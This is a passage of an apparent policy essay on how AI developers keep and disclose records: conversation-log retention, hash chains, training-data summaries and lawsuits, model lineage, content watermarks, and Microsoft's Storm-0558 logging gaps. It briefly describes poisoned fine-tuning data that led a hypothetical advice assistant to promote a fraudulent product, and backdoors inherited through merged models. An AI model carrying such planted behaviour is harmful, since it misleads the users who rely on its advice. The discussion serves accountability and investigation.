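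Under zero data retention, the developer processes a request without saving the prompt or the reply. The 2025 order did not affect customers with this arrangement because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, Willison called the order a "massive competitive disadvantage" for OpenAI, since paying API customers could switch to a provider whose deletion promises still held. The promise to delete data is therefore part of what developers sell.

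In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, and it now keeps prompts and replies from them for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Anthropic designed this published minimum to catch misuse, but it is also unusually helpful to investigators.

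OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach, in which automated checks run across related requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. But the company reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for specific models, after written notice.

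Demand for privacy was evidently strong enough that Anthropic later partly changed a retention policy it had introduced for safety reasons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required retention. After consulting more than 100 customers, the company designed a system that lets them store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts at their own expense. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use some of the newer models with zero retention.

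### What a year of logs might cost

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day. Each task takes 20 calls to the model, and the input to each call averages 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at about four bytes each. Saving the complete input for every call uses 2 megabytes per task, 200 gigabytes a day and 73 terabytes a year.

At an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing a full year of these logs costs about $17,500 a year, compared with $1,440 for 30 days' worth. At an assumed $1 per million input tokens, running the model on the agent's inputs costs more than $18 million a year, about a thousand times as much as storing them.

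The other costs of keeping a year of logs are larger than storage but harder to estimate:

| Cost | Assumption | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw storage | As above | 17,500 |
| Search index and backups | Ten times the raw storage | 175,000 |
| Engineering | Two engineers at $300,000 each | 600,000 |
| Breach risk | A 1% yearly chance of a leak affecting a million people, at $100 each | 1,000,000 |

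Breach risk is the largest expected cost here, but also the least certain. If the chance of a leak were 0.1%, its expected cost would be $100,000, and engineering would be the largest cost. Storage hardly matters in either case. Extending retention from a month to a year need not make a leak twelve times as costly, because many of the same customers return every month, though the archive will contain more of their secrets.

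The total is about $1.8 million. In the earlier model, the developer would voluntarily keep full records if they cost less than $1.5 million a year, so halving the breach risk would change its decision. Both sets of numbers are invented, but they suggest that better security could encourage record-keeping more than cheaper storage would.

OpenAI emphasised engineering and users' trust in its complaints, which fits this pattern. At the same price, storing 50 billion conversations of 10 kilobytes each would cost only about $120,000 a year. Images, audio and video would cost much more.

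### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Redaction removes names, account numbers and similar details before storage. If a company does it crudely, it can destroy evidence, as OpenAI's 19 billion redactions nearly did. Someone investigating the advisory firm's unauthorised transaction may not need the recipient's account number, but does need to know whether it matched the one the client approved. Software can keep the numbers comparable by replacing each with its own code wherever it appears and storing the key elsewhere. The GDPR still treats such a log as personal data, because the key can reverse the codes, but someone who stole only the log would learn less. Redaction is harder for ordinary prose, where a description of a rare illness can identify a person without naming them.

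With tiered retention, a company keeps some records for longer than others. It might delete complete conversations after 30 days but keep version numbers, document identifiers, tool calls and approvals for years. In the advice incident, these remaining records could show which model version was running and which documents it was using when clients began buying the fraudulent product, even after the first conversations had been deleted. Anthropic's longer retention period for flagged chats is another kind of tier, but it covers only what the classifier flags, and a classifier built to find abuse might well miss bad financial advice that is politely worded.

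An extended hold stops deletion after someone reports harm. In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion for a single user, region or product line. With such controls, a company could start a hold at the first credible complaint, without waiting for a threat to sue, and keep everyone else's data on the normal deletion schedule. It could not recover data deleted before the complaint.

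Someone other than the developer could also hold the records. The new OpenAI and Anthropic systems can leave them with the customer, which protects the customer's secrets, but the customer may be the party at fault. An independent custodian could instead hold the encrypted logs, or only the key, and release them to a court or regulator. This would prevent the developer from browsing the logs or quietly deleting them, but it would mean depending on another organisation that could suffer a breach or lose the key.

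### How a hash chain reveals a change

Whoever holds the log, an investigator needs some way to tell whether anyone has altered it. A hash chain links each entry to everything before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, || joins two values end to end, and H is the hash function, which turns the result into a short fingerprint.

Suppose a log contains three payments of $120, $900 and $75. For a toy version of H, write the previous hash in front of the three-digit payment, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 00, so the first hash is the remainder of 00120, which is 23. The second is the remainder of 23900, which is 38. Someone later changes the $900 payment to $500:

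| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Altered log | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 23 | 120 | 23 |
| 2 | 900 | 38 | 500 | 26 |
| 3 | 075 | 51 | 075 | 79 |

If the person changes only the payment, the stored hash, 38, no longer matches the recomputed hash, 26. If they also change the stored hash to 26, the mismatch moves to the third entry. They can remove the mismatch only by recalculating every later hash.

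The toy function is easy to cheat, since a payment of $803 would also produce 38. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

The owner of the log can still rebuild the whole chain. The altered log, with hashes 23, 26 and 79, is consistent, and an investigator can detect the forgery only if somebody outside the company has a copy of the original hash, 51. A developer could send its latest hash to a customer, an auditor or a public register every hour. The only entries it could then rewrite without contradicting the outside copy would be those made since it last sent a hash. An investigator could also use the outside copy to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

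A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event. If the assistant made a fourth payment without logging it, the chain would look the same. An investigator would have to compare the log with an independent record, such as the bank's.

Hash chains can be compatible with a right to deletion. The developer encrypts each entry with a separate key and puts the encrypted version in the chain. Destroying an entry's key later makes that entry unreadable, but the hashes still match. The developer has to make sure that no copy of the key remains in a backup.

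### Where the privacy explanation runs out

Some outside lawyers were unconvinced by OpenAI's privacy arguments. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag called OpenAI's response to the demand for 20 million conversations reasonable as public relations but not as law. Ryan Kriger, a former government privacy lawyer, said that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data, which is a little unfair because many users want their chat history. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, Wang also questioned why OpenAI had spent time and money removing identifying details from the whole sample if it never intended to produce it.

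Privacy probably explains much of why developers keep conversation text only briefly. Businesses ask for short retention, some of them have strict confidentiality duties, and Anthropic redesigned its monitoring to satisfy them. Privacy explains the exact retention period less well, since developers keep text for longer when they want it for training or for catching misuse. Privacy is also a convenient defence in court, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer deleted text early for its users' benefit or its own.

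Privacy is a poor explanation for missing records about the system itself. Change logs, model versions, configurations and hashes contain little or no personal data, so a developer can keep them for years without keeping anyone's conversations. If the developer deletes these records too, or never makes them, cost or exposure is a more likely reason.

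## Records of training data, model lineage and generated content

Privacy is probably not the main obstacle to keeping and publishing good provenance records, since most of them contain little that is private. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that training data is still among the subjects on which developers disclose least, and attributes some of this secrecy to copyright lawsuits. Lawsuits explain less about the missing records of model lineage, which developers have little incentive to keep because the records mostly benefit others. Lawsuits also explain little about marks on generated images, which are useless if a platform removes them before anyone checks.

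### What a training-data record can prove

When a developer adds a book to a training set, a usable record would include where the copy came from and when, what licence or other right allowed the developer to use it, what the filtering software did with it, and which models were trained on it. It would also include a hash of the file, so that an investigator could match the record to the book. With such records, someone investigating the advice assistant could find every fine-tuning example that promoted the fraudulent product, see who supplied each one, and list the other models trained on them.

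Each entry could also help somebody sue the developer, or help the developer defend itself:

| Entry | How it could help a copyright owner | How it could help the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date | The copy came from a pirate site | The developer bought the copy |
| Licence | The owner had refused permission | The owner had granted it |
| Filtering | Staff noticed pirated files and kept them | Software removed the book before training |
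| Models trained | The book went into a product on sale | The book went only into an abandoned experiment |

A training data record that helps a developer find poisoned data would be hard to keep without also making it useful to a publisher's lawyer. A searchable index would be especially attractive to such lawyers, since the publishers suing OpenAI already accuse it of concealing tools that could search its conversation logs.

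### The books in Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024, authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, court documents showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million books from the pirate sites Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It had also bought and scanned millions of others.

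How a developer obtained its training books mattered a great deal in court, even though a model learns the same thing from a purchased copy as from a pirated one. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup held that AI companies could train on legally purchased books. He considered this fair use, a US copyright exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The exception did not cover Anthropic's downloading of pirated copies to build a permanent library.

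Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, limits the class to owners of registered books "in the versions of LibGen or PiLiMi downloaded by Anthropic". By April 2026, people had filed claims for 91.3% of the works. The court gave final approval on July 20, and several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

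A list of downloaded files therefore determined who would be paid. It also determined how much Anthropic stood to lose, because US courts can award copyright owners a fixed sum per work without proof of financial loss. The usual minimum is $750 a work, which would have come to about $362 million for the whole list. If the infringement was wilful, the maximum is $150,000 a work, or about $72 billion. An entry such as "source: LibGen" is damaging because it shows that the developer made a copy and also suggests that it knew the copy was pirated.

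The authors had also wanted a class for Books3, another collection of pirated books. Alsup refused because Books3's poor metadata and fewer complete files would have made titles and authors too hard to identify, and the settlement leaves it out. An author whose book was only in Books3 could still sue alone, but few would pay a lawyer to pursue a claim worth $3,000.

The poor metadata in Books3 came from whoever compiled it, and nobody has shown that Anthropic kept bad records on purpose. Still, other developers can see that a badly labelled collection was harder to sue over than a well-labelled one. US law sometimes punishes companies for removing copyright information from a file, but generally not for failing to record where the file came from.

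*Bartz* also gives developers a reason to keep some records, because Anthropic could defend its use of the books it had bought, and a developer that relies on this defence needs proof of purchase. The ruling is therefore likely to encourage developers to keep receipts and contracts for data they acquire lawfully, and as few records as possible about other data.

### What the EU makes developers publish

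Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission wants the summaries to help copyright owners and others enforce their rights, but it also wants to protect trade secrets, so it asks for much more detail about some sources than others.

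The table compares the template with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Subject | What the template asks for | OpenAI's answer | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Names | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets on sites such as GitHub |
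| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for what kinds of content | "Other", with a description of partnerships | Yes, for text and images |
| Crawled websites | A summary of the top 10% of domain names, by amount of content | Kinds of site, such as patent and legal collections | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com |
| AI-generated data | Names of any models on the market that produced it | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | Kinds of model, without names |
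| Anything else | A description | Material written by vendors and professionals | "Acquired physical texts" |

Common Crawl is a large public archive of web pages. Its operators regularly release new versions, and neither company specifies which ones it used, so a publisher cannot look up whether its articles were included. OpenAI says the data it crawled itself begins in "approximately March 2013", more than two years before the company existed. Someone else presumably collected the earliest data, but OpenAI does not say who.

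Anthropic's "acquired physical texts" are presumably books that it bought and scanned, the source that Judge Alsup approved. The template requires developers to describe any source that the other headings don't cover, and Anthropic does so in one sentence, without titles or quantities.

The most important omission is the list of crawled websites. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that no developer had specified which sites it crawled. It gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summaries do not show whether it scraped them.

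The Commission seems to expect developers to name the domains. A footnote in its notice describes a list in the form "example.com", and it would be odd to specify the top 10% of domains if a developer could just write "legal and government resources". Developers can still argue for leaving the names out, because in the main text the Commission asks for the list "in a summarised narrative form". The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer owners of sites outside the list who ask whether their site was crawled.

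Even a perfect summary would not prove that a developer had copied a particular book. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, checks whether a developer has filled in the template properly but does not examine individual works. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that copyright owners must still prove in court that a developer used their work. It also warns that the summaries could expose developers to legal claims in some countries, which gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

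### How developers responded to the deadline

The duty to publish summaries of training content took effect on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not impose fines until a year later. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries and one Microsoft document that resembled a summary. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any.

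More summaries appeared as the date for fines approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, although the company had released GPT-5.2 the previous December. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by August 7. According to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the total had reached 80 by early December, and another 46 models appeared to need a summary but had none.

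Some of this growth reflects new models and more thorough searching. Google and OpenAI also said in January that they were still working out what the rules required. But two summaries that appeared in the last week before enforcement look like a response to the fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On August 24, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

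The deadline increased the number of summaries more than it improved their quality. Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary on transparency, which includes clarity and completeness, and on usefulness to people who want to act on it. They use 242 questions they developed, score each applicable answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, and give important questions more weight. By early December, no summary from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta had a usefulness grade above D+, while Google's had a C.

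These grades measure more than legal compliance, because the researchers count optional information as if it were compulsory. They also depend partly on individual judgement, since one person scores each summary and another checks the result. But the ranking fits fairly well with the idea that fear of copyright claims discourages disclosure. The best grades include those for the publicly funded Swiss model Apertus, for Pleias, which trains on openly licensed text, and for the image company Bria AI, which uses only licensed data. These developers risk little by describing their sources. However, they also have fewer trade secrets to protect than OpenAI does, which could also explain the ranking.

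The rules give developers until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer may leave out information about such a model if, despite its best efforts, the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, but it must state and justify the gap. This is reasonable because developers cannot recover records that never existed, but it also means that a developer with good old records has to disclose more than one with poor records.

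### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, also known as the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022, and developers must publish documentation again whenever they substantially modify a system. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve items, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
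- whether they contain copyrighted material
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the developer cleaned or altered them
- when it collected the data and first used it.

The items that California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose would together make a fairly good provenance record, but the law requires only a "high-level summary". Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed the required items without identifying any specific dataset. OpenAI wrote that its data includes material "that may be protected by copyright", which is true of almost any large collection of text. Anthropic gave more context and disclosed that it uses a general-purpose web crawler.

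Goodwin, a law firm, emphasises trade secrets more than lawsuits as a reason not to publish detailed lists of training data. Developers spend heavily on choosing and cleaning data, and a rival could copy their methods from such a list. But a developer worried only about rivals could still keep full records and show them to a regulator in confidence. Developers that fear copyright owners would hesitate to do even that, because a court could order them to hand the records over.

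The penalty for violating AB 2013 is also unclear, since the law's text contains none, as an article on Mondaq points out. The law firm Perkins Coie cites a legislative analysis that expected California to enforce AB 2013 through the state's unfair competition law. The firm also observes that developers may have to reconstruct records of data they collected years earlier. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep these records as they collect data, which could be its most useful effect.

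Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law on December 29, 2025, arguing that it takes trade secrets and compels speech. The trial court refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. xAI's appeal was still under way in late October.

Orr has a deeper objection to both laws. Engineers assemble datasets by trial and error, then write a summary that describes the result as if they had planned it. The summary may list the dataset's contents without explaining why the developer chose one filter over another or whose complaints it considered. Investigators need those reasons too. To learn why a filter missed the poisoned examples in the advice incident, they would need the notes someone made when setting it up.

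### Models that lose their history

Developers often build a model by fine-tuning an existing one, called the base model, or by merging two or more. Merging combines the models' weights, sometimes by averaging them. If a weight is 0.8 in one model and 0.2 in another, the merged model gets 0.5. But 0.6 and 0.4 also average to 0.5, so nobody can recover the parent models from the merged weights alone. The new model may inherit a backdoor, a licence condition or text from a pirated book, and its users will not know unless someone recorded which models it came from.

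Signatures and bills of materials can preserve a record of a model's lineage. To sign a model, the publisher hashes each file, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files are exactly what the publisher released. A bill of materials is a structured list of what went into the model. Existing formats, such as CycloneDX and SPDX, can record the base model, the datasets, the software, the licences and the version of each.

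A signature on a model's weights and a bill of materials work best together. The signature proves who released the weights but not what they were derived from. The bill of materials describes that ancestry, but if it is unsigned, anyone could have edited it. A publisher that signs both can't later deny making those claims, though they could still be false.

Neither record takes much work if the developer starts early, but most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model two years after its release. Every company that uses a descendant needs to know at once, but the person who fine-tuned one of those descendants over a weekend gains almost nothing from recording which model they started from. They may even prefer not to disclose it if the base model's licence restricts what they can sell.

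Documentation was already patchy before the new laws. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an earlier study of Hugging Face, a site where people share models, in which Liang and colleagues found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, the usual page of documentation. Cards vary widely in what they cover, so even a model with a card may have no record of the earlier models it was built from.

Measurements from 2026 show similar gaps among major developers. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but, as of early December, not for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. The AI Accountability Lab suggests this might be allowed if Sol is derived from Luna, but the lab could not tell whether it is. Google sometimes publishes one document for a whole family of models, even when it trained them quite differently.

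The EU template helps a little with tracing lineage, because it requires a developer that modifies a model to identify the original and describe only the data it added. SpeakLeash, a Polish project, described its Bielik model as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. The record can still have gaps, since the original may be old enough that its developer does not yet have to publish a summary. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 had this problem in January. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and very few small fine-tuning projects come close to that.

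Investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of a model's lineage afterwards, which is rarely possible with other missing records. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so someone with both models can compare them and see that they are related. Comparing weights does not help with distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another, because the two sets of weights may look nothing alike. Only the developer's own records would then show the connection. OpenAI named three of its models that produced data for GPT-6 Astra, which shows that a developer can disclose this when it wants to.

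### How marks on generated content work

Generated content can carry its own record. C2PA, a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches signed metadata to a file. For an image, it works like this:

1. The AI tool calculates a hash of the finished image.
2. It writes a manifest, which contains the hash and statements about which tool made the image, when, and whether it used AI.
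3. It signs the manifest with its private key and adds a certificate that identifies the key's owner.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has altered the image or the manifest, the check fails.

An editing program that supports C2PA can add a second manifest that refers to the first, building a history of the image. The manifest is metadata stored separately from the pixels, so a screenshot does not copy it, and many websites remove metadata when they compress uploads. An image without a manifest may therefore be either a real photograph or a fake.

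A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. For text, one common method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model chooses each word, and makes the model slightly favour green ones. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an ordinary passage of T words should contain about T/2 green ones. A detector calculates how unusual the actual number, g, is:

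z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

For a 200-word passage with 140 green words, z is (140 − 100) / √50, or about 5.7. The probability of this happening by chance is less than one in 100 million. For a 20-word passage with 14 green words, z is only about 1.8, so a detector can't be confident about a short message. Rewriting the text also weakens the evidence because it replaces green words.

Watermarks carry little information. A detector may be able to identify the company whose tool made an image, but usually not who requested it or how they edited it. Many developers therefore combine watermarks with provenance metadata. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes OpenAI's use of C2PA metadata with Google's SynthID watermark. OpenAI had extended the combination to audio by August 2026 and planned to add text later.

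### Why a mark needs everyone's help

A mark informs a viewer only if the tool adds it, the platform preserves and displays it, and the viewer notices it. Suppose that 90% of AI images carry a mark when they leave the tool, half of those keep it on upload, platforms display half of the remaining marks, and viewers notice a fifth of the displayed marks. Viewers would then notice a mark on 4.5% of AI images. If developers marked every image, the figure would rise to 5%. If platforms instead preserved and displayed every mark, it would rise to 18%.

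Social platforms have performed poorly at labelling AI-generated content. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, including its C2PA metadata, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Around the same time, the news site Indicator tested five platforms with more than 500 AI-generated posts, and they correctly labelled about 30%. Platforms may have improved since then, but these results came years after many of the companies involved had promised to support such labels.

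A developer can also lose customers by marking generated content. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text but had not released it. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Students and office workers who pass off its text as their own have a reason to switch. A law requiring all developers to add marks would reduce this loss of customers, because users would have less reason to move to a rival.

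### Two laws that require marks

The EU and California now both have transparency laws that cover AI-generated content. Article 50 of the EU AI Act also covers certain other uses of AI. The California AI Transparency Act, which is separate from AB 2013, covers only generated content. A 2025 amendment delayed the California act's start and extended it to platforms.

| | Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
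|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose systems generate content and are on the EU market | Those whose systems have more than 1 million monthly users |
| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Required mark | Machine-readable, and detectable as AI-generated | Hidden data on the developer, system version and time, plus an optional visible label |
| Detection tool | Not specified in the article | Free and public |
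| Start | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 |
| Platforms | No duty to preserve marks | From January 1, 2027, large platforms must detect and show standard provenance data, and must not knowingly remove it |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

Both laws require marks only as far as is technically feasible, so it is open to dispute whether text must be marked. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the December date comes from an amendment to the AI Act. The grace period applied only to the machine-readable mark, and organisations that publish deepfakes have had to label them visibly since August. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, nobody has to go back and label content from before the rules took effect.

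The law firm COBALT notes that a voluntary code of practice on marking accompanies Article 50. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed it by mid-August. Signatories have only promised to follow the code, and the grace period ended too recently for anyone to have measured how many older systems now comply.

California's rule for platforms is the more promising one because, in the example above, even perfect marking by developers achieved almost nothing, and only platforms could make a large difference. Article 50 does not cover platforms, but those that preserve marks for Californians may well do so for everyone, since running two systems would be more trouble.

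### Which records respond best to the law

Legal pressure should work best for getting developers to mark generated content, mainly because violations are easy to detect. A regulator can generate an image, run a detector and know within minutes whether the developer has complied. Marking also creates little risk for the developer. A mark can link a harmful deepfake to the tool that made it, but it reveals nothing about the books used to train that tool.

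Developers have responded to the threat of fines mostly by publishing summaries of their training data. Dozens now exist, but a regulator cannot tell from a summary whether the developer based it on detailed records or wrote it from memory. More detail would also invite more legal claims like those in *Bartz*. Fines of up to 3% of turnover could outweigh developers' fear of such claims, but only if the AI Office treats vague answers as violations. Its response to the missing domain names will be an early test of whether it does.

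The law has done little to require records of model lineage. A large developer would probably comply with a duty to sign its models and identify their parents, since this is inexpensive and the records would rarely prove infringement. Enforcing the same duty against an anonymous account that uploads a merged model would be much harder, unless the hosting site refused to publish models without a bill of materials.

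## Pressure from customers, auditors and insurers

Business customers can give developers a reason to improve their logs by refusing to buy products with poor ones, whether or not the law requires better logging. Auditors can apply similar pressure by withholding a favorable report, and insurers by charging more. Customers have been trying this the longest, mostly with ordinary software, and one of the best-documented cases involves Microsoft's email service.

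### The log that revealed an intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and 503 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group, which is linked to the Chinese government, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by an official panel of government and industry experts, explains how hackers broke into Microsoft's email service. When someone logs in, the service issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had stolen one of these keys, so they could make their own passes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts too.

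The State Department noticed signs of the intrusion on June 15. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched for odd patterns in MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. They knew what normal access looked like, including which applications usually read the mail. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated the alerts and contacted Microsoft the next day. The FBI and CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, wrote in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) that they knew of no other log that would have detected the intrusion.

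The State Department had this log only because it had bought G5, a premium government licence. Steven Adair, president of the security firm Volexity, was helping another victim that had a cheaper licence, E3. Microsoft had told this victim about the intrusion, but Adair could find no evidence of it in the data available to the customer, according to SC Media. The UK victims also lacked the enhanced logs, which made it hard for British investigators to verify what Microsoft said about the hackers' earlier activity.

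Accounts differ on whether Microsoft made this record for E3 customers and withheld it, or never made it. SC Media reports that Microsoft logged the access but generally did not let E3 customers see the log. Directions on Microsoft (2023), an independent analyst firm, wrote that E3 did not log the reading of individual emails. Either way, Microsoft identified 21 more organisations after the State Department's call, so it had evidence that most of its customers lacked.

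### What Microsoft could not find out

Microsoft's own records had gaps too. Microsoft said the intrusion began on May 15, but the Board heard that it might have started earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days. May 15 is 31 days before the State Department noticed anything, so a 30-day limit would have produced roughly that date even if the hackers had been reading the mail for longer.

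How the hackers stole the key was harder to establish. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break its encryption. Its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published in September 2023, describes the route Microsoft considered most probable. A system that signed tokens crashed in April 2021, and software saved a snapshot of its memory with the key inside. Someone then moved the snapshot to a less protected network for debugging, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account they had taken over. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft "due to log retention policies".

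Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the public post until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. For six months, customers had reason to think that Microsoft had found and closed the leak. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

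The more likely reason Microsoft kept its logs only briefly is that two-year-old logs had little everyday use, so nobody had paid to keep them. Nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits was the reason, and it seems less likely because Microsoft was itself a victim and assigned many teams to investigate.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft did not. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to signing keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016, so this rule would have required records going back seven years. The Board also wanted cloud companies to give every customer a log of all access to its business data, including access by the company's own staff,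 free of charge and for at least six months.

### Why vendors charge for logs

Charging extra for logs can be profitable because some customers value them much more than others. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers and spends $1 per customer to provide logs. Twenty customers would pay up to $50, and the other 80 would pay up to $5. At a price of $50, the vendor makes 20 × $49, or $980. At $5, it sells to everyone but makes only 100 × $4, or $400. It therefore charges $50, and 80 customers go without logs even though each would pay $5 for logs that cost $1 to provide.

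The price also does not reflect the upgrade's benefit to other people, which no single customer would count when deciding whether to pay for it. The State Department's premium licence allowed Microsoft to find and warn the other victims, most of whom could not have detected the intrusion themselves.

Senator Ron Wyden made a harsher accusation, telling Cybersecurity Dive that Microsoft's security business, worth more than $15 billion, gave it an incentive to sell customers insecure products and then "upsell them on cybersecurity add-ons". That goes too far as an explanation of the intrusion, because it embarrassed Microsoft badly and no add-on would have prevented it. His narrower complaint, that Microsoft's pricing kept useful logs from customers who needed them, has much better support.

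CISA argues that technology companies should provide good audit logs "at no extra charge or additional configuration". One reason to make logging the default is that customers otherwise have to choose it before they know whether they will need it. If a company discovers an intrusion in June and upgrades its licence that day, it still won't have logs for May.

However, free logs still cost the vendor money, which it may recover by raising prices for everyone, including small customers who have nobody to read the logs. The State Department caught the hackers because its staff had written their own detection rule and took an ambiguous alert seriously. The Board accepted that many customers would still need to buy tools to analyse their logs.

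Microsoft gave way about a week after it disclosed the intrusion in July 2023. It agreed to give standard customers the detailed email logs and more than 30 other types of log, and to extend the default retention period from 90 days to 180. Microsoft had promised the rollout for September, but on September 11 Office 365 for IT Pros (2023), a site for people who administer Microsoft's software, reported that an attempt to switch on the email log for an E3 mailbox still failed. A few federal agencies tested the expanded logs first, and the other agencies began to receive them in February 2024, whatever licence they had.

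This is good evidence that customers can change what a vendor records, and that the earlier restriction was more about pricing than technology. But the change took the theft of a cabinet secretary's email and public criticism from a senator and two government agencies. An ordinary company that asked for a free log in 2022 would probably have been told to buy the premium licence.

### When customers don't use the logs

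The US government had already tried to improve logging at its own agencies. After the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers reached many agencies through an update to widely used software, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31 in 2021. It specified which events agencies had to log and set a scale for grading their logging, from tier 0 ("not effective") to tier 3 ("advanced"), which they had to reach by August 2023.

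The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 23 of them against the deadline. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) gives these results:

| Tier in August 2023 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| 3 (advanced) | 3 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 1 (basic) | 3 |
| 0 (not effective) | 17 |

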